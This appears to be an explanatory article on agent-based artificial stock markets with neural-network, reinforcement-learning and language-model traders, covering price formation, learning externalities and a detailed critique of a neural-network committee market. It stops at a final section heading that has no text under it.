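# Artificial stock markets with learning traders: how they are built and what they show about prices, wealth and market power

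## What is an artificial stock market, and why fill it with learning traders?

An artificial stock market is a computer simulation in which programmed traders exchange shares under fixed rules while a researcher records the prices, the trades and each trader's wealth. It is a kind of agent-based model, in which the programmer specifies how individuals behave and the behaviour of the whole system follows from their interactions. Axtell and Farmer, in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, contrast this with the usual practice in economics, which is to write down and solve equations for an equilibrium (a state that nobody has a reason to disturb). In an artificial stock market, the programmer instead runs the simulation and observes how the price moves.

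Simulation lets researchers observe what a share is truly worth and run the same year twice with one rule changed, which they can't do in a real market. Axtell and Farmer liken each run to a sufficiency theorem, because it shows that certain traders following certain rules are enough to produce a result. Real markets may still produce the same result in some other way. Researchers also repeat their runs with new random numbers, because the outcome of a single run may be due to chance.

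### Shares, orders and prices

A share is part-ownership of a company. Its holder receives dividends, which are payments the company makes to its owners, and can sell the share. The fundamental value of a share is what it is worth based on its expected future dividends. If traders expect a share to pay 5 a year forever, and a safe investment yields 5% a year, the share's fundamental value is 100, because 100 in the safe investment would also pay 5 a year.

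An order is an instruction to buy or sell. A market order is filled immediately at the best available price, while a limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept. The exchange keeps unfilled limit orders in an order book. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the cheapest shares on offer are 200 at $585.94, then 200 at $585.98, then 200 at $586.10. A market order for 500 shares would use up the first two batches and half of the third. The buyer would pay an average of just under $585.99 per share, and the lowest remaining offer would be 16 cents higher than before.

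That movement is price impact: how far an order of a given size moves the price. In real markets, according to Axtell and Farmer, average impact follows a square-root law,

Δp = K σ √(Q/V),

where Q is the size of the order, V the trading volume, σ the volatility (the typical size of price changes) and K a constant of around one. An order four times as large therefore moves the price only about twice as far.

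Much of the field takes its types of trader from the mathematical model in Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), which has three roles. An informed trader knows something about the share's value that the price does not yet reflect. Noise traders place random orders that carry no information about value. Market makers quote a price and take the other side of the orders that arrive. The informed trader makes a profit because the random orders hide the informed ones. Real exchanges also have market makers. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes them on its investor page *Market Maker* as firms that stand ready to buy and sell a particular share continuously at publicly quoted prices.

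### One period of trading

Almost every artificial stock market repeats one short cycle, often hundreds or thousands of times. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a small recent example, in which noise traders, a market maker and traders whose orders come from a large language model trade a single stock for 100 rounds.

1. Traders observe. They receive the current price and whatever else the design allows, such as past prices, dividends, news, or their own cash and shares. The language-model traders also see a signal of the fundamental value, which the researchers set at 100, raised to 120 in round 33 and cut to 90 in round 66.
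2. They forecast the next price, the next dividend or both. Some designs skip this step and go straight from observation to order.
3. They place orders. A trader that expects a rise buys, usually within the limits of its cash.
4. A price results. The program adds up the excess demand, meaning the shares that traders want to buy minus the shares they want to sell at the current price, and turns it into a new price by some rule.
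5. The program updates the accounts: cash, shares and any dividend.
6. Traders learn. They compare their forecasts with what happened, or look at their profits, and adjust.

Designs differ most at the fourth step. Ross and colleagues use the rule

P(t) = P(t−1) + δ · net(t)/N,

where net(t) is the excess demand, N the number of traders and δ a number that sets the price impact. Suppose that ten traders together want to buy 60 shares and sell 20, and that δ is 0.5. The price then rises by 0.5 × 40/10, which is 2. A small δ gives a deep market, which absorbs large orders with little movement, and a large δ gives a thin one. The rule is cruder than the square-root law, since doubling the excess demand doubles the movement, but it makes the consequences of each order easy to trace.

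### The benchmark that learning replaces

Standard theory omits the sixth step because it assumes the traders have already finished learning. The rational-expectations benchmark is the price that would hold if all traders knew how the market works and forecast without bias. Dividends can still surprise them, but their errors average out to zero and contain no pattern that anyone could use to forecast better.

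A small calculation shows how much this asks of them. Ignore risk, and suppose that traders will pay whatever makes the share exactly as good as the safe investment. Today's price is then

p = (f + d)/(1 + r),

where f is the price they forecast for next year, d the dividend they expect and r the safe rate of interest. Take d = 5 and r = 5% again. A forecast of 100 gives a price of 105/1.05 = 100, so the forecast agrees with the price it brings about, and this is the benchmark. Now let everybody forecast 110. The price becomes 115/1.05, or about 109.5. If they forecast 110 again next year, the price will again be about 109.5, and a belief that is 10 too high about value will have cost them a forecasting error of half a point. The market barely corrects them.

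If half the traders forecast 110 and the other half forecast 100, the price comes to about 104.8 and both groups are wrong. Either group would do better by moving its forecast towards the other's, but doing so would also move the price. Each trader's best forecast depends on the others' forecasts, so there is no fixed target to learn. A trader can reach the benchmark by reasoning alone only if it knows the dividends and the interest rate, and knows that everyone else is reasoning the same way.

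Many economists found this last requirement hard to accept. Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, trace the objection to Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that a theory should credit people only with the information and computing power they actually have. There was also evidence against the benchmark. If prices already reflect all available information, only new information should move them. Axtell and Farmer describe a study in which the economists Cutler, Poterba and Summers looked up how the *New York Times* had explained each of the 100 largest daily moves in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, between 1946 and 1987. Only about a third of the explanations included what they considered real news. The newspaper attributed the largest move, a fall of more than 20% on October 19, 1987, to worry over the dollar's decline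 and fear that the United States would not support it. Deciding what counted as real news took judgement, and a newspaper can miss the true cause, so the exact fraction deserves little weight. But later work that compared price jumps with news feeds over shorter intervals linked an even smaller share of them to news.

Without the assumption, the modeller has to choose how traders forecast. There is only one way to forecast without bias but there are many ways to fall short of it, and a modeller who picks one by hand may be building the result into the program. Traders with fixed habits also miss chances to profit. In a simple market of random orders that Axtell and Farmer discuss, rises tend to be followed by falls, and a trader with a very simple strategy could profit from the reversals. Random traders never notice this pattern, but learning traders might, and they would weaken it by exploiting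 it. The main reason to use learning traders is that the modeller supplies a procedure for improving strategies, and the strategies themselves become a result of the simulation.

### Stylised facts

Researchers judge whether a simulated price behaves like a real one by checking it against stylised facts, which are statistical regularities found in nearly all real price records. Most of them concern returns, the percentage changes in price from one period to the next. *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (2023) uses a list that the mathematician Rama Cont drew up in 2001, and *Heterogeneity and feedback in an agent-based market model* has a shorter version. Four of these facts matter most here.

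- Returns are nearly unpredictable: except over intervals of some 20 minutes or less, past returns give almost no help in a simple linear forecast of the next one.
- Returns have fat tails, meaning that very large rises and falls come far more often than a bell curve would allow.
- Volatility clusters: in Benoit Mandelbrot's words, "large changes tend to be followed by large changes, of either sign", and the effect can last for weeks.
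- Trading volume is heavy, more than the standard models can easily account for, and it goes up when prices are volatile.

Returns can be unpredictable even when volatility is clustered. The size of yesterday's price move roughly indicates the size of today's, but gives almost no indication of its direction. Heavy trading volume is harder to reconcile with the benchmark, because traders who all make the same forecast have little reason to trade with one another. Choi and Choi cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's view that differing expectations are one important reason people trade.

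A simulation should reproduce these facts, but doing so is only weak evidence that its explanation is the right one. According to Choi and Choi, even simple models with a few types of trader can reproduce all of them.

### Given prices and reacting prices

What a simulation can show depends on where its price comes from. Some simulations use a given price, which comes from outside the simulation, usually from historical data, and which the simulated traders cannot move. Others use a reacting price, which the traders' own orders determine or move.

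Professional investors mostly test their strategies on recorded prices. Balch and colleagues call this market replay. The program steps through the historical record, and the strategy under test buys and sells at the prices in it. Replay is suited to testing whether a trader can forecast, or whether it would have made money with orders too small to affect prices. It cannot produce a bubble or show how one trader moves the price, because the prices are already fixed. The record also doesn't change in response to what the trader learns. Balch and colleagues warn that a learning strategy may come to exploit conditions that would disappear if other traders could respond, which would make its results look too good.

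Some set-ups fall in between. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) studies markets in contracts on future events. Its learning market makers post quotes, and the program matches recorded orders against them. The traders who placed those orders never reprice or withdraw in response. The authors acknowledge that this amounts to assuming negligible price impact, and they soften the assumption by adding one other simulated trader that adapts to the quotes.

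*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for language-model traders that includes both arrangements. In its exogenous layer, the price takes the same path whatever the trader does. In its endogenous layer, the trader faces five fixed opponents, and an imbalance between buying and selling changes later prices. In *ABIDES-MARL* (2025), the price impact emerges from the quotes of competing market makers, which are also learning, whereas Ross and colleagues choose δ by hand.

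Historical prices are real, but simulated prices that react to trading are only as believable as the simulated traders behind them. Balch and colleagues name this dependence as the chief weakness of interactive simulation. Still, any claim about bubbles, collusion or market power (the ability to profit by influencing the price) requires a price that reacts.

### Four ways to learn

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns inputs such as recent prices and dividends into an output such as a forecast. Training compares the output with what happened and shifts the weights a little to reduce the error. With enough weights, the formula can capture relationships that nobody wrote into it.

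A genetic algorithm is a search method that, over many generations, discards poor candidates and copies, mixes and randomly alters the better ones. In an artificial market, the candidates may be forecasting rules or sets of weights for a neural network. The method can work without an explanation of why the good candidates succeed.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The trader's only feedback is a score, typically its profit, rather than examples of correct orders. So it has to try orders that look unpromising now and then, in case they turn out well.

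A language-model trader gets its forecasts or orders from a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The simulation describes the market to the model in words and turns its written reply into an order. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which such a trader takes in market information, stores experience, reasons, trades and learns from the outcome. The trader can learn without any change to the model's weights. Lin and colleagues hold the model fixed and let only its written memories, skills and working rules change. The model may also make only part of the trading decision, as in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), where it decides whether to buy or sell and conventional rules set the price of the order.

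### From random orders to language models

Economists began to simulate individual households and firms on computers in the late 1950s. In 1993 Gode and Sunder used the simplest kind of trader, a program that submits random bids and offers, to find out how much of a market's efficiency comes from its rules alone. They called these programs "zero intelligence" traders, and many simulations still use them as background traders.

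The first artificial markets with learning traders date from the same years. The best known is the Santa Fe market, whose traders evolved their forecasting rules with a genetic algorithm. Choi and Choi observe that the models of the 1990s had detailed traders but a simple market mechanism. In the 2000s modellers focused more on the mechanism, and more of them simulated full order books. The flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, increased that interest.

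Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, then let reinforcement learning handle a far wider range of situations. Simulators also became more capable. ABIDES, the open-source program that Balch and colleagues used in 2019, keeps time to the nanosecond and can run the same strategy against replayed history or a population of simulated traders. In *ABIDES-MARL*, several traders learn at once in the same market.

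Xia and colleagues date the first complete language-model trading systems to 2022 or later. By the end of September 2026 they had counted 80 studies that tested such a system's orders in a backtest, a simulation or live trading. *Simulating Financial Market via Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) created a market made up entirely of these traders, gave them different strategies and starting capital, and subjected them to an interest-rate cut and an inflation shock. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put language models into a laboratory market well known for producing bubbles and crashes with human players. The 2026 market of Ross and colleagues has the same roles as Kyle's 1985 model, with language models as the informed trader.

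## How do neural-network traders learn?

A modeller who gives a simulated trader a neural network must still choose what the network outputs, how training changes its weights, and whether the trader learns only from its own results or also from those of others. *Evolution of trading strategies among heterogenous artificial economic agents* (Beltratti and Margarita, 1992) describes one of the earliest markets with such traders. LeBaron notes in *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market* that the trading strategies in this market came from neural networks and that some traders were more sophisticated than others. Beltratti and Margarita later wrote a book with Pietro Terna, *Neural Networks for Economic and Financial Modelling*, which contains several more designs. Marks describes each of them in a review of the book.

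### Forecasts, holdings and orders

In the simplest arrangement the network only forecasts, and a fixed rule turns the forecast into an order. Gil-Bazo, Moreno and Tapia (2005), in *Price Dynamics, Informational Efficiency and Wealth Distribution in Continuous Double Auction Markets*, built traders like this. In a continuous double auction, anyone may post an offer to buy or sell at any moment, or accept an offer already in the order book. Each network takes in ten numbers and forecasts the next day's return:

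forecast = Σⱼ vⱼ · s(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ),

where the x's are the inputs, the w's and v's are weights, and s is an S-shaped curve. The inner sum runs over the ten inputs and the outer one over eight hidden units, the intermediate steps between input and output. That makes 88 weights to adjust, leaving aside a few constants. The forecast return gives a forecast price, and the trader buys one share if the cheapest offer is at least S dollars below that price, where S stands for the cost of trading. It sells if the best bid is at least S dollars above. With a forecast of 100 and an S of 1, it would buy at 99 or less and sell at 101 or more. Nothing in this rule ever improves with experience. Some markets replace the single network with a committee, whose averaged forecast guides one player.

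A network can also output the trader's holding directly. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025), the network outputs the share of the trader's wealth to put into the stock, a number between 0 and 1. Any forecast is implicit in the network's weights.

A network can instead output an order. Beltratti, Margarita and Terna gave one trader a network with a single output that meant sell, wait or buy. Margarita and Beltratti had each network choose both a price and a quantity in an earlier market, described in *Stock prices and volume in an artificial adaptive stock market* (1993). They divided the traders between two strategies and found that a more even mixture raised trading volume without visibly raising price volatility.

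It becomes harder to tell what a trader has learned as its network makes more of the trading decision. Anyone can compare a forecast with the price that followed, but an order to buy might reflect an expected rise, an attempt to spread risk or an accident of training. The book has twenty pages on techniques for extracting rules of thumb from the network's weights, and Marks found none of them particularly convincing.

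### Errors, evolution and rewards

Where the output is a forecast, training can work on the error. If E is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, the update for each weight is

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w.

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate the slopes ∂E/∂w, starting from the output and working back through the layers. The traders of Gil-Bazo and colleagues retrain every 50 simulated days, going through their data 200 times. A network with enough hidden units can fit almost any record, including the parts that are pure chance, so a small error on past prices does not guarantee a good forecast.

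An order usually has no such target, because the record contains the price that came next but not the order the trader should have placed. Beltratti, Margarita and Terna therefore gave their trader the general goal of becoming rich and ran a genetic algorithm on the carmaker Fiat's share prices from 1987 to 1989 to find weights that achieved it. They also tried different numbers of hidden units, and a genetic algorithm can evolve the architecture too. Marks points out that a genetic algorithm searches more widely than backpropagation, which heads for the nearest local optimum. On Fiat's prices for 1990, which the search had not used, the best trader came within 1% of what perfect foresight would have earned. This is a remarkable result, but it comes from only one share in one year.

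The book describes another way to handle the missing target, called cross-targets. The network guesses both its own actions and their effects, and training brings the two sets of guesses into agreement. One trader that learned this way faced a share price that rose and fell in a regular wave. It sold all its shares and held only money, although it could have made a steady profit by buying at the bottom of each wave and selling at the top. Consistency among a trader's guesses therefore doesn't guarantee success.

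With reinforcement learning, much depends on how the modeller defines the reward. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, start from the reward

r = (e · R − c · |Δe|)/σ − penalty,

where e is the fraction invested (0, a half or 1), R the next return, c the cost of trading, Δe the change in the fraction invested and σ recent volatility. The penalty applies to shares held during a crash. They then create three types of trader by changing the reward alone. The "rational arbitrageur" pays extra penalties for volatility and frequent trading. The "manipulator" earns a bonus for trading a lot and gives little weight to the future, and the "herd-follower" earns one for holding more after the price has risen. Nobody writes a strategy for any of them.

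### Copying the successful

A trader that learns individually compares its results with its own earlier results, or with those of other strategies it might have used. A trader that learns socially copies others who have done well. Vriend (2000), in *An illustration of the essential difference between individual and social learning*, drew attention to how this choice affects computer simulations. As an invented example, suppose that a trading habit costs the trader who adopts it 1 and every other trader 3. An individual learner tries the habit, finds itself poorer by 1 and drops it. Social learners see that the trader with the habit has lost less than the others, so they copy it, and everyone ends up worse off.

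Imitation also spreads strategies that succeeded by luck. *Agent-Based Computational Economics and Finance* (Semet, Gelly and colleagues, 2003) describes a 1997 model by the economist Lettau in which each trader is a single number that sets how many shares it holds for a given expected gain. A genetic algorithm breeds new traders from the successful ones. Theory gives the exact best value for this number, and the population came close to it but tended to settle on values that were too risky. This is probably because the algorithm judged traders on too few results, and over a short run the richest traders are often those who took large risks and were lucky.

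A genetic algorithm models individual learning if each trader keeps a private pool of candidate strategies, and imitation if each trader is one candidate in a common pool, as in Lettau's model. In one of the markets in the book by Beltratti, Margarita and Terna, "smart" and "dumb" traders may learn by imitation, "naive" traders never learn, and the proportions of the three shift as the simulation runs.

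### Learning from prices that do not react

Like the Fiat trader, the three types of trader studied by Aldridge and colleagues learned from given prices. Aldridge and colleagues trained each type separately on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026, so the traders never interacted or affected prices.

Aldridge and colleagues found that herd-followers had the most frequent episodes of stress, though short ones, and that manipulators had the fewest but longest. "Stress" here means hours in which the strategy itself lost more than 2%, so it measures a trader's losses rather than the stability of the market. The manipulators received a bonus for frequent trading, but they could not learn to manipulate the price because their trades did not affect it. The findings also come from one training run per setting, which the researchers judged by eye, and on two of the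 three currencies one version of the rational trader stopped investing. The researchers present the pilot as a source of hypotheses, and it gives weak support to their recommendation that regulators should target kinds of behaviour instead of setting uniform limits on volatility or turnover.

A large trader also needs to learn to limit the size of its orders, and training on a given price doesn't teach this. Because its orders don't move the price, the trader earns the same return per share on a huge order as on a tiny one, so its reward doesn't discourage huge orders.

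### Learning among learners

When prices react to trades and the other traders are also learning, the relationship a trader is trying to learn keeps changing, so weights that fitted last month's prices may not fit this month's.

In Gil-Bazo and colleagues' model, the share pays no dividend, so the networks can learn about its fundamental value only from the trades of a few informed traders. These trades are mixed with random orders and the orders of trend-followers. When informed trading made prices more efficient, the informed traders earned less and the networks, which had less noisy prices to learn from, earned more.

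In *An Artificial Stock Market* (Sommer and Hanusch, 1998), 50 networks learn at once in a market where excess demand moves the price. Each network turns good and bad news into a highest and a lowest price for the next period. It then uses the other traders' price limits to estimate which end of its range is more likely, and forecasts a price in between. Over 1,000 periods, the traders adapted to one another and their total forecasting error fell. In one run, two traders dropped out late and newcomers replaced them. The first newcomer was an optimist with fresh capital. Its buying pushed the price towards its expectations, and the forecasts of the 48 remaining traders got worse.

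Two of those traders had started with identical weights but different learning rates, 0.5 and 0.8. The faster learner forecast better for much of the run, but made larger errors than the slower one after the newcomers arrived. Sommer and Hanusch explain that it had adapted so closely to the old population that it gave almost no weight to the poor, unimportant traders whom the newcomers replaced. This is a single run, but any trader that adapts closely to the others depends on their staying the same.

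However much learning improves, no method can forecast well on data from every source. In *Theory of Interacting Neural Networks*, Kinzel takes any method for forecasting a sequence of ups and downs and constructs a sequence in which each move is the opposite of the forecast. The method is then always wrong, while random guessing would be wrong half the time. Kinzel built such a sequence against a perceptron, the simplest neural network, and trained a second perceptron with different starting weights on it. The second perceptron was wrong 78% of the time.

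Still, learners do not always hinder each other. Kinzel also studies a game in which traders repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. If 101 traders choose at random, the typical imbalance between the sides is about 10. When each trader is a perceptron that learns from the history of winning sides, the imbalance falls to about 6. The calculation assumes very small learning rates, so each trader's behaviour changes little from one round to the next.

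### Reinforcement learners with price impact

Gufler and colleagues measured how much learners lose by learning together. Their market has one large investor representing everyone else. Its demand for a share depends on the price, five characteristics of the company, such as profitability, and a hidden part called latent demand, which covers sentiment and anything else the characteristics miss. They estimated this demand from the reported holdings of American investors between 1982 and 2021, and chose ten shares that were as different as possible, among them IBM, Coca-Cola and the shoe company Weyco.

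The characteristics and the latent demand both drift back towards their averages, which makes returns partly predictable. A price raised by a burst of sentiment, for example, will probably fall. But trading on these patterns is costly because it moves prices. With the estimated demand, buying 1% of a company's shares raises the price by about 2.7%, so a trader who bought that much to profit from an expected rise of 2% would lose money.

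One, two or five learners enter this market, with combined wealth equal to 1%, 5% or 10% of the share's market value. In each period, a learner sees the company's characteristics and the price before its own trade. It then puts a fraction θ of its wealth into the share and the rest into a safe asset. It cannot borrow or sell short. It sells the share one period later, and its reward is the return on its whole portfolio.

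The learning method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), uses two networks per trader. The actor takes in the market signals and outputs θ. The critic takes in the signals and a value of θ and estimates the reward. After every trade, the program stores the signals, the θ and the return in a memory of up to 100,000 trades. It draws 500 of them at random and adjusts the critic to reduce its squared error. Then it uses the critic to train the actor. If a slightly larger θ would raise the critic's estimate, the program adjusts the actor's weights to output a larger θ in that situation. Slowly changing copies of both networks supply the critic's targets, which keeps the targets from changing abruptly. Because θ can take any value, the method suits portfolio choice better than simple Q-learning, which has to round situations and actions to fit a table.

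During training, the program draws θ at random from the whole range between 0 and 1 instead of following the trader's actor, so that the trader experiences every kind of choice. To the rest of the market, it is a noise trader. This harms the other learners in two ways. The random orders blur the link between signals and returns. They also mislead the learners about trading conditions after exploration stops, when all the learners buy at the same favourable moments and drive up the price against each other.

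Gufler and colleagues compared the learners with a rational-expectations benchmark whose traders also allow for their own price impact. The learners' responses all went in the right direction. For all ten shares, they invested more when the signals indicated a higher return. They also invested a smaller fraction when they were richer, and a larger one when the same total wealth was split among more traders. But they responded less to wealth than the benchmark traders did. The average θ of a lone learner holding 10% of market value was 28 percentage points lower than that of a lone learner holding 1%, compared with a 37-point difference in the benchmark. When five learners shared the 10%, their average θ was only 7 points lower, compared with 29 in the benchmark. The learners' θ also varied when the researchers changed the signals without changing the expected return, with a standard deviation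 of between 0.24 and 0.41.

The table shows the loss in returns on new data, with exploration switched off. Its last column isolates the effect of the other learners' exploration by comparing a trader trained while they explored with one trained against their finished strategies.

| Traders | Joint wealth | Benchmark return per period | Learners' shortfall (points) | Part due to others' exploration (points) |
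|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.6% | 0.9 | none |
| 1 | 5% | 2.9% | 1.6 | none |
| 1 | 10% | 2.2% | 2.2 | none |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5% | 2.4% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.8% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1% | 4.4% | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 5% | 1.9% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 10% | 1.2% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

In the worst case, five learners that together held 10% of market value lost about 1.8% per period and would have done better holding only the safe asset.

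Gufler and colleagues call the harm that one trader's exploration does to others a learning externality. They make it their main explanation for the shortfall, but it is the smaller effect in their own figures. Exploration by others lowers a trader's returns by at most one point, while the difficulty of finding the best response to opponents with fixed strategies lowers them by 1.7 to 2.9 points. (The two can add up to more than the shortfall because opponents who trade imperfectly leave more profit to be had.) A lone trader with 10% of market value falls 2.2 points short even when nobody else is exploring, and pairs of learners of that size do better than the lone trader. Training alongside benchmark traders instead of exploring learners raised returns by up to 2.8%, but that swap changes the opponents' strategies as well as removing their noise, so the one-point figure is the better measure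 of exploration's effect.

The learners made the market more efficient but slightly less liquid. Gufler and colleagues measure efficiency by the share of price variation that public information cannot predict. Five learners with 10% of market value raised this share by 6.5%, and the benchmark traders raised it by 10.1%. To measure liquidity, the researchers temporarily increased the supply of shares and recorded how much of the resulting price fall the traders prevented. The benchmark traders prevented 15% of it, while the five learners made it slightly worse. The learners responded to the lower price as if it reflected weak demand, which recovers slowly, whereas the benchmark traders knew that the extra supply would disappear one period later. Much of this gap arises because the supply of shares was constant throughout training, so the learners had no chance to learn about such shocks. Gufler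 and colleagues did not determine how much exploration contributes to the efficiency and liquidity gaps.

They concede that real firms explore less freely than this, since most training takes place offline on recorded data. But those records contain the trades of earlier algorithms, and each firm that retrains and redeploys changes the market for the rest, so a weaker form of the externality may remain. European rules already require firms to test trading algorithms in a controlled environment before using them. Gufler and colleagues recommend testing an algorithm alone first, in a market where prices react to its orders, and then with other learners. The lone trader's results support testing it alone first, because a simulation with reacting prices would reveal its losses at large trade sizes before it traded against rivals.

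## How does a market of neural-network committees run, from forecast to consensus?

*Scalability and Optimisation of a Committee of Agents Using Genetic Algorithm* (Marwala, De Wilde and colleagues, 2007) describes a market in which a committee of neural networks guides each player. The market is small enough to follow from the first forecast to the last trade. Marwala and colleagues first presented the work at a symposium in Paisley, Scotland, in 2001 and put the paper online in 2007. They write in the abstract that "no player has a monopolistic advantage", a claim that the market's design makes almost impossible to contradict.

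The market came out of a European project on populations of interacting programs, known in the project as "infohabitants". According to CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, the project aimed to study the scalability, openness, adaptability and stability of such populations, with online shopping as an application. This probably explains why the paper covers computing time and the variety of the networks more than prices or wealth.

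### From fifty days of prices to one forecast

The players trade the Dow Jones, the Nasdaq and the S&P 500, and the model treats each index as a single share. The program gives every network a random number of hidden units between 1 and 10 and trains it on the previous 50 trading days. Each network then forecasts the next price from the current one, and the player's forecast is the simple average of its networks' forecasts.

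Averaging the forecasts of a player's networks removes the errors on which the networks differ but keeps the errors they share. Suppose three networks forecast 51, 52 and 53, so the player expects the average, 52. If the price is 52, the errors of the first and third networks cancel and the committee is right. If the price is 50, all three networks are too high, and the committee is too high by 2.

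In *Multi-agent Approaches to Economic Modeling*, a book chapter that describes the market again, Marwala (2013) calculates how much a committee of three networks reduces error. If the networks' errors are uncorrelated, the committee's mean squared error is a third of their average. But networks that learn from the same 50 days probably make many of the same mistakes. If their errors are equally large and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the committee's error is (1 + 2ρ)/3 of the average. With a correlation of 0.9, the committee removes only 7% of the error instead of two thirds.

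The chapter also derives a weighted average, in which each network's weight is inversely proportional to its mean squared error. If the three networks have errors of 1, 2 and 2, their weights are a half, a quarter and a quarter, and the forecast becomes 51.75. The genetic algorithm adjusts the weights over time, although the chapter still describes the forecast as the plain average in its trading rules.

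### Buying, selling and the order of play

Each day, the program announces a price from the historical record, and the players trade at that price under four rules.

- A player tries to buy if its forecast is above the announced price and to sell if it is below.
- A player that expects a rise of x% tries to buy x% of the shares available on the market.
- A player will sell at most 40% of its holding "at any given stage".
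- The program draws the order of play at random.

Suppose the price is 50 and 1,000 shares are on offer. Player A, whose forecasts are 51, 52 and 53, expects a rise of 4%, so it tries to buy 40 shares. Player B holds 200 shares and expects a fall, so it may sell at most 80. The paper gives a formula for how much to buy but only an upper limit on how much to sell.

B's 80 shares are part of the 1,000 on offer, and for the moment A is the only buyer. The paper does not explain how the program pairs buyers with sellers. If sellers are served in the order drawn, B sells 40 shares to A if it comes first, but none if another seller with 40 shares comes first. When the price then falls to 48, B loses 320 if it sold the 40 shares and 400 if it sold none, even though its forecast and initial holding are the same in both cases.

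The order also matters to buyers. Suppose another player, C, expects a rise of 10%. If A goes before C, A buys 40 shares and C buys 10% of the remaining 960, which is 96. If C goes first, it buys 100 and A buys 4% of the remaining 900, which is 36.

Either way, 864 of the shares on offer remain unsold. The next price in this market comes from the record whatever the players do, so the surplus can't push the price down until more players want to buy. Chance therefore determines which sellers find a buyer.

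### When trading stops

Trading continues at the announced price until the players reach consensus, meaning that all of them are satisfied. Marwala and colleagues add that trading then no longer increases the players' overall wealth. If shares are valued at the announced price, no trade ever increases it, because A pays 2,000 in cash for 40 shares worth 2,000. The condition makes more sense if each player values the shares at its own forecast. A then expects to gain 80 by buying 40 shares at 50. If B forecasts 48, it expects to avoid a loss of 80 by selling them. On this reading, the players reach consensus when no remaining trade would benefit both sides by their own forecasts.

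It is still unclear when a player counts as satisfied. After A buys its 40 shares, its forecast is still 52 and the price 50, so under the rule it buys another 4% of the remaining shares. If A were the only buyer and kept taking turns, it would own half of the 1,000 shares after 17 turns. Only a shortage of cash or sellers would stop it, and the paper does not state how much cash players start with or whether they can borrow.

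The 40% limit raises a similar problem. If a "stage" is a trading day, B can sell at most 80 shares that day. If it is a turn, B can sell 80 shares, then 48 of the remaining 120, and so on, so the limit only slows B's selling. The simplest version that is certain to stop allows each player one request per day.

### The printed decision formula

The paper also sets out the decision to buy or sell as a formula. It multiplies the expected percentage change in price by a quantity of available shares to get a "decision factor":

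df = Δp · Qᵢ, with i ≠ m.

The player sells if |max(df)| < |min(df)| and buys otherwise. The paper uses m for the stock in one step and for the player in another, and it does not define i.

If i indexes the other players, df has one entry for each of their holdings. Suppose a player expects a 4% fall and two others hold 100 and 300 shares. The entries are −4 and −12, and since 4 is less than 12, the player sells. If it expects a 4% rise instead, the entries are 4 and 12, and it buys. On this reading, the formula is a roundabout version of the rule in words.

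The maximum and minimum could instead be taken over the three indices. Suppose 1,000 units of each are available and a player expects the Dow Jones to rise by 4%, the Nasdaq to fall by 1% and the S&P 500 to fall by 6%. The entries are 40, −10 and −60, so the player sells, presumably the S&P 500, and makes no other trade. Under the rules as described in words, it would buy the Dow Jones and sell the other two.

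Anyone rebuilding the market would have to choose between these versions and correct the printed loop, which moves on to the next day without returning to the step that makes new forecasts. Marwala's chapter leaves out the formula and the loop and gives the rules only in words.

### Reselecting the networks

After 50 days of trading, a genetic algorithm revises the networks' architectures. The program evaluates each network's performance and writes its number of hidden units as an eight-bit string in Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ by a single bit. It then cuts pairs of strings at a random point and swaps the ends, including between players. For example, if the program codes the numbers directly, 3 hidden units is 00000010 and 6 is 00000101. Swapping the last two bits gives 00000001 and 00000110, which stand for 1 and 4 hidden units.

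The program also occasionally flips a bit at random. It is more likely to copy architectures with smaller forecasting errors, and it drops weaker ones, then retrains all the networks on recent prices. Wealth plays no part in the selection, so getting rich through a lucky place in the order of play does not help a player spread its architecture.

### Smaller networks and longer computing times

The average number of hidden units fell steadily and settled at around 3. It would have started at 5.5 if the program had drawn the starting numbers evenly from 1 to 10. Small networks probably did better because larger ones more easily fit chance movements in only 50 days of prices. A network with one input and one output has 10 adjustable numbers with 3 hidden units and 31 with 10 hidden units.

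Marwala and colleagues also tracked how much the networks varied, which they call complexity. Variation fell among networks with a linear output, which can take any value, and stayed about the same among those with a logistic output, which an S-shaped curve keeps within limits. They conclude that players develop common features as they adapt to the market. But repeated copying and swapping can make a population more alike even when no architecture is better than another, and the paper does not separate this effect from adaptation.

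Computing time grew linearly with the number of players and with the number of networks per player, as expected when every network trains separately. For example, 20 players with 5 networks each need 100 training runs. Markets of language-model traders have the same problem when every trader calls the model. In *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) increased the number of traders in two such simulators from 50 to 500. The number of tokens (pieces of text that a model reads and writes) rose from 3.6 million to 36.9 million in one and from 3.8 million to 38.4 million in the other, but the simulated index did not consistently follow the real one more closely. In their own design, the model interprets the news once for each type of investor and ordinary formulas produce the individual orders, so token use stayed roughly constant between 50 and 1,000 traders.

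### Did any player have a monopolist's advantage?

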